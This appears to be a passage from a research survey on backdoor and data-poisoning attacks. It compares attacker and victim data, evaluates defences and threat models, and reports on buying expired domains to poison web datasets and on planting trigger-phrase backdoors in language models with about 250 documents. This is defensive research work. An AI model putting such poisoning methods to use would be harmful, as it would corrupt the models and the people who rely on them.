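The 2019 experiments could not show whether broad pre-training helps an attacker whose target pictures come from the web. Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP using one web picture for each task, and succeeded at least 99.3% of the time in six tests. But they used reference pictures that the victim's classifier recognised, so the result doesn't show how often an arbitrary web picture would work.

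As auxiliary data, they used the 50,000 small training pictures of CIFAR-10, a tiny and narrow set compared with CLIP's own training data. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 1.8 points, which suggests that an attacker can alter a broadly trained model without anything like its original data. However, the method of matching the clean model may explain much of this result, because ordinary poisoning with portraits ruined the two ImageNet models of Lv and colleagues, which also had broad training.

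Broad pre-training did not make triggers carry over from one kind of picture to another. OpenFlamingo uses CLIP's image encoder, and its ordinary captioning held up well when the tuning pictures were repainted. As the share of Expressionism pictures rose from 20% to 100%, the patch model's CIDEr score on COCO fell only from 88.7 to 83.0, but the patch almost stopped working. This is probably because pre-training had taught the model to recognise people and dogs in many styles, whereas it could learn the attacker's patch only from the tuning pictures.

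A more varied tuning set seems to have helped the attack where pre-training did not. In another test, Liang and colleagues mixed their altered examples with 350,000 from several public datasets. The patch succeeded on 81.3% of COCO pictures when 0.2% of the examples were poisoned, and on 99.9% when 1% were. That set was also much larger and included ordinary pictures, so the test can't separate the effect of variety from that of a partial match with the user's data.

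These models are small by current standards (OpenFlamingo's language model had about a billion parameters), and none of the papers compares a narrowly trained model with a broadly trained one under the same mismatch. Researchers could start by repeating Jia and colleagues' food photograph experiment on CLIP, with the same trigger, victim tasks and number of pictures, to see whether the loss on house numbers shrinks.

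## Defences when attacker and victim hold different data

A defence can inspect only the victim's training images, the trained model and the images the model later receives. The attacker's own images may appear in none of these. For example, the stop-sign photographs used to create a latent backdoor stay with the attacker. A contributor's poisoned photographs, however, enter the training set, where a filter might detect that they came from another camera. A difference between the attacker's and victim's data should therefore matter most to defences that search the training set, and less to those that repair the model.

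### Four defences against the latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues tested four defences, all on the ideal face task, where the attack always succeeded and the student model was 91.8% accurate. They did not repeat the tests on their practical tasks.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every image, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. It can't check the teacher, which has no label for the target, so Yao and colleagues ran it on the student, using the student's training data. The pattern it found looked very different from the real trigger. They think this is because the search runs from the image to the final label, whereas the backdoor acts on an internal layer. They don't report whether the wrong pattern would still have shown that the model had a backdoor.

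Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least to classification and then retrains the model on clean data. The attack began to weaken after a quarter of the neurons were removed, but accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. Blurring the input images reduced the attack's success rate faster than it reduced accuracy, but getting the success rate below 20% also brought accuracy below 65%.

Retraining more layers was the only defence that worked. The attack's success rate fell to 0% once the victim retrained any layer before the one that carried the backdoor. Accuracy also fell as the victim retrained more layers, because the victim had too few pictures to adjust so many weights. Yao and colleagues suggest that victims estimate the earliest layer an attacker could use, perhaps by carrying out the attack themselves, and retrain from there.

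Retraining should also work against an attacker with phone photographs, because it breaks the link between the trigger and the target's features wherever those features came from. But it could reduce accuracy more, since the practical iris student had only 160 training pictures, while the ideal face student had 6,000. Blurring might reduce accuracy less, because an attack built from pictures that differ from the victim's may succeed by a smaller margin and so need less blurring to stop it. These predictions are untested.

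### Why physical triggers escaped detection

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on their face-recognition models, which had real objects as backdoor triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the models with dot stickers, 30% of those with white tape and 10% of those with sunglasses, but none of those with tattoos or a bandana. Its search for small changes might explain why it missed the bandana, but not why it missed the tattoos, which were also small.

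Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the training set for images that produce unusual internal features. Activation Clustering found 41% to 54% of the poisoned images but also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so it was worse than guessing. Wenger and colleagues found that clean and triggered images activated largely the same neurons. They suggest that real objects used as triggers, unlike a pasted square of noise, resemble things the model has already learned from clean photographs.

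Spectral Signatures detected 41% to 45% of the poisoned images. Removing the flagged images and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. Poisoned images had made up a quarter of the training set, and the more than half that remained were evidently enough to keep the attack working.

STRIP blends each incoming image with random clean images and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, as it should if the image contains a strong trigger. When the triggers were real objects, they faded in the blend, and STRIP caught only 11% to 41% of the images containing them.

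The clean and poisoned photographs of the volunteers were taken with the same phone model, so these detectors could not use camera differences to tell them apart. The detectors might find more poisoned images if the attacker had used a different phone, but they might then be detecting the phone instead of the trigger.

### From easy datasets to realistic ones

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested 15 defences against five attacks: *BadNets*, a blended picture, slight warping, AdvDoor and Narcissus. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four network designs, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, with unpoisoned models for comparison.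 They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took 170 days of computing time.

On MNIST, a defence called PDB kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. The table shows results for six defences on CIFAR-100, averaged over the attacks and network designs.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no attack |
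|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | After training | 33.2% | 25.0% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| PDB | During training | 36.7% | 20.7% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 18.1% | 17.5% | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | During training | 63.5% | 95.3% | 57.9% | 69.1% |
| BadExpert | After training | 73.9% | 98.7% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| META-SIFT | Before training | 22.7% | 68.3% | 12.3% | 12.6% |

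Several defences cost a good deal of accuracy even when there was no attack. BadExpert preserved accuracy but stopped few attacks.

The ranking of defences changed completely on ImageNet-1K, so a defence's results on one dataset did not reliably predict its results on another. NAD severely damaged accuracy, and PDB did not finish within the time limit. Only META-SIFT worked, keeping accuracy between 66% and 80% and attack success at or below 1%, although it had ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100.

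Some of these failures may come from poor settings. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understated what several of them could do. Chance also affected the results. In ten repetitions of one *BadNets* test, the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

The experiments varied the dataset, the network, the attack and the number of poisoned images, and showed that changing the dataset can break a defence. They did not vary the source of the attacker's images, so they can't show whether a difference between the attacker's data and the victim's makes a defence stronger or weaker.

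### The defender's own reference images

Many defences compare suspicious data with a small set of images known to be clean. In the paper that introduced *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when a few poisoned images get into that set. One detector caught 99.95% of the *BadNets* images when it had 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. On German road signs, a repair method called I-BAU reduced attack success to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.8% when eight of them were poisoned.

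Checking images by eye is not enough. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 professional annotators in the META-SIFT study missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. A carmaker could instead take its own reference pictures, but these would all come from its own cameras, while its training images might come from many different cameras.

*SCR* describes a detector for which this difference could matter. The defender needs the full training set, control over training, and by default 30 clean, labelled images of each class. That means 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The defender first trains a classifier on the suspicious data. For each training image with features h, the detector then finds the mixture of reference images from the same class that comes closest to it, by choosing weights αⱼ that minimise

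‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ²

where hⱼ are the features of the reference images, the weights are at least zero and add up to 1, and λ discourages reliance on a few references. What the mixture can't explain is the residual, h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ. Images with the same trigger should have residuals that point in roughly the same direction. The detector looks for such a shared shift in every class, singles out any class where it is unusually strong, and flags the images that lie furthest along it.

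Across twelve attacks and three datasets, the detector found over 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. After retraining without the flagged images, attack success was below 1%.

The false-alarm rate is low partly because it is averaged over all classes, while the detector removes images only from the classes it flags. If it flagged only the attacked class, as in the paper's worked example, it wrongly removed about a fifth of that class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and over two-fifths on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The model's accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after perfect removal of the poisoned images.

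The reference images in these tests came from the same datasets as the training images. Suppose the carmaker's references are all dashcam frames, but a third of its stop-sign training images are unpoisoned phone photographs. No mixture of dashcam frames would reproduce the look of phone photographs, so these photographs would share a shift, much as poisoned images do. The detector could then flag them, unless the other classes had a similar share of phone photographs, so that "stop" did not stand out. Adding phone photographs to the references should help, but those would have to be clean.

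Defenders who repair a model instead of searching its training set may have more freedom in which data they use. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) trains a copy to imitate the backdoored model on unlabelled images, including images from a different distribution. Against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and German road signs, this removed the backdoors with negligible loss of accuracy. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) synthesises images from the model itself, so that the backdoor-removal method I-BAU can work without a clean dataset. Attackers have used similar methods to alter models without the original data.

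### What removing one trigger leaves behind

Researchers usually call a repair successful when the original trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that other patterns may still activate the same backdoor. They first measure the direction in which the original trigger moves an image's features:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

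where μ_trig and μ_clean are the average features of images with and without the trigger. For each new image, they then search for a faint change that makes the model predict the target class and also moves the features along d. They call the result an alternative trigger.

Two repair methods, BAN and NAD, were tested on CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of trigger. After BAN, the original triggers worked 9% to 21% of the time and the alternative ones 74% to 87%. After NAD, the figures were 8% to 10% and 63% to 85%. The repairs failed to stop the alternative triggers even though the defender had excellent data. BAN used clean images equal to 5% of the training set. NAD used a clean model trained on the entire unpoisoned dataset, and a victim who had that model would not need to repair the backdoored one.

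These results don't prove that the backdoor survived. Optimised changes of this kind can fool ordinary networks too, and the experiments did not include the same search on a model without a backdoor. Before any repair, a standard search that ignored d reached the target class 97% to 99% of the time for three of the four triggers. Alternative triggers are also harder to use than a sticker, because the attacker needs full access to the model and has to compute a new trigger for each image.

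Alternative triggers may help a defender who only wants to detect a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues point out that any pattern that activates the backdoor can reveal it. The "wrong" trigger that Neural Cleanse found in 2019 might have been such a pattern, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Keeping the training set secret

Keeping its data secret would protect a carmaker only as much as mismatched data weakens the attack, because secrecy turns an ideal attacker into a practical one. In the 2019 tests with several target pictures, the practical attacker's success rate was between 0 and 9.2 points lower than the ideal attacker's. Yao and colleagues designed their attack for someone who never sees the student's data, and the checkerboard trigger can be designed without any images.

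Keeping the victim's data secret could help more against a contributor whose poisoned images have to resemble that data. But in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, variety mattered more than a matching domain, and a contributor can often find varied images without knowing what the victim has. A small leak might also undo the benefit of secrecy, since a few original images among the repainted ones were enough to make the small patch work again.

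No experiment in this literature seems to test data secrecy as a defence by comparing attacks on the same model before and after a leak. The available evidence favours changing the training procedure instead. The latent backdoor attack's success rate fell by a few points when the attacker used images from another source, but it fell to nothing when the victim retrained layers the attacker hadn't expected. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the dataset for poisoned images.

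### Filtering out pictures that look foreign

A victim could also discard every training picture that seems to come from a different source than the rest. Suppose a carmaker has 10,000 pictures, including 1,000 clean phone photographs and 50 poisoned ones. A filter that recognised phone photographs perfectly would remove all 50 poisoned photographs, but also the 1,000 clean ones. Without any phone photographs in its training data, the network would probably do worse on pictures from unfamiliar cameras.

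Real filters are less accurate, and poisoned images don't always look unusual. When *SCR* flagged images by the size of the residual instead of its direction, detection fell from over 99% to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, 10% of the images in the attacked class carried the Narcissus trigger. One filter chose the images closest to a typical member of each class, as reconstructed from the trained model, and every image it chose from the attacked class was poisoned. Narcissus makes images look more typical of their class, so a filter that treats typical images as clean can select poisoned ones.

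Discarding more data isn't a good solution either. Han and colleagues compared their defence with others against Narcissus and three attacks that poison atypical images. Only one other defence reduced attack success significantly more than theirs, but it discarded so many images that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. Their method instead compares each image with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. They found the spread of the clean examples across classes mattered more than their number.

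A filter could even help some attackers. Rare, correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes weaken an edge-case backdoor. If the filter removed them but missed some of the poisoned photographs, the attack would probably grow stronger.

All these tests used poisoned images from the victim's own dataset. No one seems to have directly measured how many poisoned phone photographs a filter would catch among dashcam frames, or how many clean ones it would wrongly remove.

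Filtering the student's training set is useless against an altered teacher, because every picture in the set is clean. The victim has to examine the model or its inputs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) tests the model's final layers for a poisoned class and needs no images. This method would suit a finished student better than a teacher whose labels don't yet include the target. *DEFUSE* (2026) is designed for altered encoders and assumes the defender knows nothing about their training data. It uses public image generators and internet pictures to reconstruct an image from the encoder's features, then checks whether the reconstruction shows the same thing as the input. If a yield sign with a sticker were reconstructed as a stop sign, the victim would have reason to distrust the encoder.

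## Stating data assumptions in a threat model

A carmaker has to decide which attackers to expect before it can choose a defence. For each kind of data, a threat model should record what the attacker knows about the victim's images, which images the attacker holds, and which they can place in the training set or in front of the camera. An attacker can have one of these without the others. For example, a person who enrols in a face-recognition system can place pictures without knowing anyone else's. The attacker in the 2019 stop-sign test held phone photographs but placed none of them.

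### Why "black-box" is too coarse

Researchers use the term "black-box" for attackers whose knowledge varies widely. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, point to one paper in which the "black-box" attacker knows every feature the model uses, and another in which the attacker sees only the raw data. Real systems don't fit such labels well. For example, a commercial malware detector might combine a publicly known architecture with private training data and a mix of known and secret features.

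Definitions of "black-box" still differ. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Abad and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can influence the model only indirectly, for instance by putting stickers on stop signs and hoping that pictures of them end up in the training data. The "black-box" attacker in *Diversity Matters* has the complete clean training set and would count as gray-box under both definitions.

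"Gray-box" is even broader, since Abad and colleagues apply it to everything between the two extremes. Vassilev and colleagues say one common gray-box assumption is access to "data distributed identically to the training data", which is the same as the ideal scenario of 2019.

The sticker example also shows that an attacker with little knowledge can still have data that closely matches the victim's. If the carmaker's own cars photograph the signs, the poisoned images come from the victim's cameras, even though the attacker has never seen a training image. However, the attacker cannot control how many pictures are taken or how they are labeled, so this would be a clean-label attack.

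"Practical" has the same weakness, since different papers apply it to the target data, the retraining data or the trigger.

### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues replace the single scale from white-box to black-box with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which properties of the input does the attacker know, and can the attacker see their exact values?
- Algorithms: does the attacker know the type of model, the training method and the model's parameters?
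- Instances: how much of the training set does the attacker know, and is it enough to train a good substitute?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and what side effects do the changes have?

They tested the scheme with StingRay, a poisoning attack that uses no trigger. The attacker chooses one picture, such as a photo of a dog, and slightly alters correctly labelled pictures of another class, such as cats, so that the victim's model will classify that photo as a cat. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with full knowledge succeeded on 70% of 100 chosen pictures. Attackers who had only part of the training set, or part of it plus other pictures from the same source, succeeded on 62% to 69%. With 100 pictures, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

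The same attack on a detector of malicious Android apps gave clearer results, because Suciu and colleagues ran it 1,717 times for each setting. The attack succeeded 50% of the time when the attacker had the whole training set and 27% of the time with a tenth of it. The rate was 21% when the attacker had that same number of apps from the same source, but none from the victim's training set. Having fewer examples therefore lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points, and having different examples lowered it by another 6.

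An attacker with data from "the same source" as the victim may thus have either the victim's actual files, as in *BadNets*, or other pictures from the same collection, as in Yao and colleagues' ideal scenario. A threat model should distinguish both from an attacker whose images come from a different source, a case that Suciu and colleagues mentioned but did not test.

Differences between cameras can also affect the features dimension. To simulate an attacker who doesn't know how wide a self-driving car's camera view is, Suciu and colleagues cropped the edges of the attacker's images. They first tested an evasion attack, which alters an input to a trained model rather than the training data. On handwritten digits, its success rate against the victim's model fell from 80% to 3% or 7%, depending on the crop. The attacker would not have noticed, because the attack still worked 67% or 86% of the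 time on their own model. StingRay was much less sensitive to cropping, with success rates of 63% and 71%.

FAIL's single dimension for training instances is not enough to describe a backdoor attack. The attacker's stop-sign photographs, auxiliary images and poisoned images may come from three different sources, and the attack-time inputs from a fourth. The leverage dimension doesn't record these sources, since it covers which features the attacker can change but not which camera took the picture. A threat model for backdoors therefore needs a separate entry for each kind of data.

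When reviewing a paper, Suciu and colleagues also suggest asking whether the threat model limits the attacker along each dimension and whether the experiments test that limit. The 2019 paper sets and tests a limit on the source of the target data, but does neither for the camera that would photograph the trigger.

### Capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues list what an attacker can do separately from what the attacker knows. Their six capabilities are control of the training data, the model, the test inputs, and the source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit", which means the attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training set needs to control both the training data and the test inputs. The latent attacker needs to control the teacher model instead of the training data. A clean-label attacker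 works under the label limit.

This scheme describes access but not where the data comes from. An employee who copies the carmaker's dashcam frames and an outsider who uploads phone photographs both have "control of training data", though their poisoned images could have very different effects.

An older scheme by Guo and colleagues divides attackers by whether they control all or part of the training process and whether they can choose labels. It also includes the poisoned share of the whole training set and the poisoned share of one class, which can differ greatly. For example, the 520 checkerboard images in the ImageNet test made up 40% of their class, but only about 0.4% of the training set if the 100 classes were equally large.

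### A warning from a common benchmark

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) showed how much an attack's success can depend on conditions that a threat model leaves out. They re-created the original tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 and then changed the conditions. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture. The other two attacks are Hidden Trigger and the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues. The table gives success rates, each from 100 trials.

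| Test conditions | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Turner and colleagues | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| Common training method, with random crops and flips | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
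| ResNet-18 pre-trained on separate data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

(The main text of the paper gives 19% instead of 12% for Convex Polytope with the common training method.)

Flipping a picture is a mild change because the object, camera and light stay the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues used it because they could not photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again. An attacker who wanted a car-detection system to miss their own red car would face larger changes, since the car would appear from new angles and in different weather. A backdoor doesn't depend on one exact picture, but the two backdoor attacks also nearly stopped working under the common training method.

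Attacks appear weaker in the last row, where the teacher and student learn from different data, but a change of architecture can explain this. Three of the attacks were designed for transfer learning, but the original tests used CIFAR-10 both for pre-training and for the victim's further training. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, and concluded that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable. But for Feature Collision and Hidden Trigger, they also changed the architecture to ResNet-18. Compared with the ResNet-18 row, all three attacks did better with separate data (16% against 4%, 100% against 88%, and 25% against 18%). The training method also differed between these tests, so they don't prove that separate data helped the attacker.

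Neither backdoor succeeded more than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 when all the attacks had to meet the same limits, including those on the size of the alterations, the size of the trigger, and the number of poisoned images. Later attacks such as Narcissus are much stronger, so these low rates are weak evidence of the present danger.

The share of poisoned images also did not reliably predict an attack's success. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while that of Turner and colleagues' attack rose from 6% to 92%.

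### Exaggeration or upper bound?

Such results may mean that idealised tests overstate the danger. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. Their real-world examples are the 2016 corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, mass emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and altered ransomware samples sent to the VirusTotal service. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit, and Vassilev and colleagues describe no hidden trigger in any of them. An ordinary website owner may also have little influence on a dataset. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no site supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any class.

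The other reading is that an idealised test gives an upper bound, which defenders should plan for. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attackers. Attackers can also often improve their data with little effort, by taking more photographs, using a public model in place of the victim's data, or finding a few pictures from the right source.

A success rate that looks poor in a research paper may be good enough for an attacker who can try many times. Suppose that mismatched data reduced a sticker's success rate from 100% to 20% per passing car. If ten cars passed and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would misread the sign would still be 89%. With the same success rate and three attempts at a guarded door, the chance of at least one success would be 49%. Real attempts with the same sticker and model would tend to succeed or fail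 together, so both figures are probably too high.

However, "upper bound" is not quite accurate, because an ideal test applies only to the attack that the researchers tried, and that attack may not make good use of the extra data and control. The checkerboard computed without any images slightly outperformed a version computed from the whole training set. In one StingRay test, an attacker who could alter only three-quarters of each picture succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 70% for one who could alter all of it.

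Defenders should therefore use the ideal scenario for any data that an attacker could easily photograph, download or buy. A carmaker should assume that attackers can get good pictures of stop signs. It has less reason to assume that they have its private dashcam frames, since getting those might take a break-in or a dishonest employee. To estimate how many attacks will happen, it would need to know how often attackers get such access as well as how often their attacks succeed.

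### Buying a place in the victim's data

When a model is trained on images from the web, an attacker may be able to tamper with the victim's own data source cheaply. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that some domains in these lists had expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its images for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

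At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control over at least 0.32% of the face dataset PubFig, or about 190 of its 60,000 images. Narcissus needed only three poisoned images in its PubFig test, but all three had to show the target person.

Such an attacker can also download the rest of the dataset from the same public list, so the target data and auxiliary data can match the victim's. The captions are fixed, but this doesn't restrict the attacker to clean-label attacks. They can look for an address with the caption "stop sign" and put a picture of a yield sign there.

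Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. This shows that an attacker can get enough images into the dataset to change a model's behaviour, but the attack had no trigger, so it does not show how well a backdoor would work. If a web-trained model were used in a car, it would receive dashcam frames during an attack, and these could still differ from the poisoned images.

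*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports no sign that anyone had used its method, replacing images after a dataset is collected, against the two datasets it checked. Six of the ten datasets it originally studied now follow its advice on verifying that an image file hasn't changed since collection. However, websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, and about 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed within months of its release. A strict check would discard them along with any poisoned ones.

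### How many poisoned examples?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a large language model as a small one. Researchers have often assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, to make the models output gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

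The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

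These experiments concern text, and image attacks may behave differently. The poisoned data also closely matched the test data, since the poisoned documents began with excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of text, and the test prompts came from other parts of it. The experiments therefore don't show whether an attacker with a different kind of text would need more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, though further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor.

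The result suggests that having more data does not automatically make a victim safer, contrary to a common assumption. Researchers should therefore report the number of poisoned examples as well as their share of the training data.

### The main attacks compared

The table compares each attacker's data with the victim's training data. "Match" means that the images come from the same source, whether or not they are the same files. "Not needed" means that the attacker needs no data to design the trigger or alter the model. "None" means that the attacker places nothing in the victim's training set.

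| Attack | Target data | Auxiliary data | Poisoned images | Attack-time inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, road signs | Not needed | Not needed | Match | Match, plus one photograph of a real sticker |
| Real glasses, Chen and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Partly match | Differ |
| Clean-label attack, Turner and colleagues | Match | Match, but differ in one test | Match | Match |
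| Latent backdoor, road signs | Match in the ideal test, differ in the practical one | Differ | None | Both kinds tested |
| Narcissus | Match | Differ | Match | Match |
| *DFB* | Differ | Differ | Match | Match |
| Checkerboard | Not needed | Not needed | Match | Match |
| Patch on out-of-domain images, Ziqiang Li and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Differ | Match |
| Edge-case backdoor | Not needed | Match | Differ | Differ, but match the poisoned images |
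| Objects worn on the face, Wenger and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Match in the main test | Match in the main test |
| Clean-label physical attack, Dao and colleagues | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| *BadEncoder* | Differ | Differ | None | Match |
| Data-free injection, Lv and colleagues | Not needed | Differ | None | Match |
| Captioning models, Lyu and colleagues | Not needed | Differ | None | Match |
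| Repainted pictures, Liang and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Match | Differ |

None of these attacks has a mismatch in every column. The target data rarely differ, partly because many attacks don't need any. In the last column, "match" usually means that software added the trigger to one of the victim's test images.

### A short reporting standard

Researchers could make future results much easier to compare by following a few rules:

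- State the source of all four kinds of data, and say whether the attacker has the victim's own files, other images from the same source or images from elsewhere.
- Change one source at a time, and keep the victim's task, architecture and training method fixed.
- State the number of classes in the victim's task.
- Give the number of poisoned images, their share of the whole training set and their share of each poisoned class.
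- Report the success rate on the attacker's own model as well as on the victim's, since an attacker can usually measure only the first.

A threat model for the practical road-sign test of 2019 could state its data assumptions briefly: "The victim trains a 17-class model on American road signs. The attacker has a large set of German road signs and 10 phone photographs of a stop sign. The attacker releases the teacher model and places no images in the victim's training set. Software adds the trigger."
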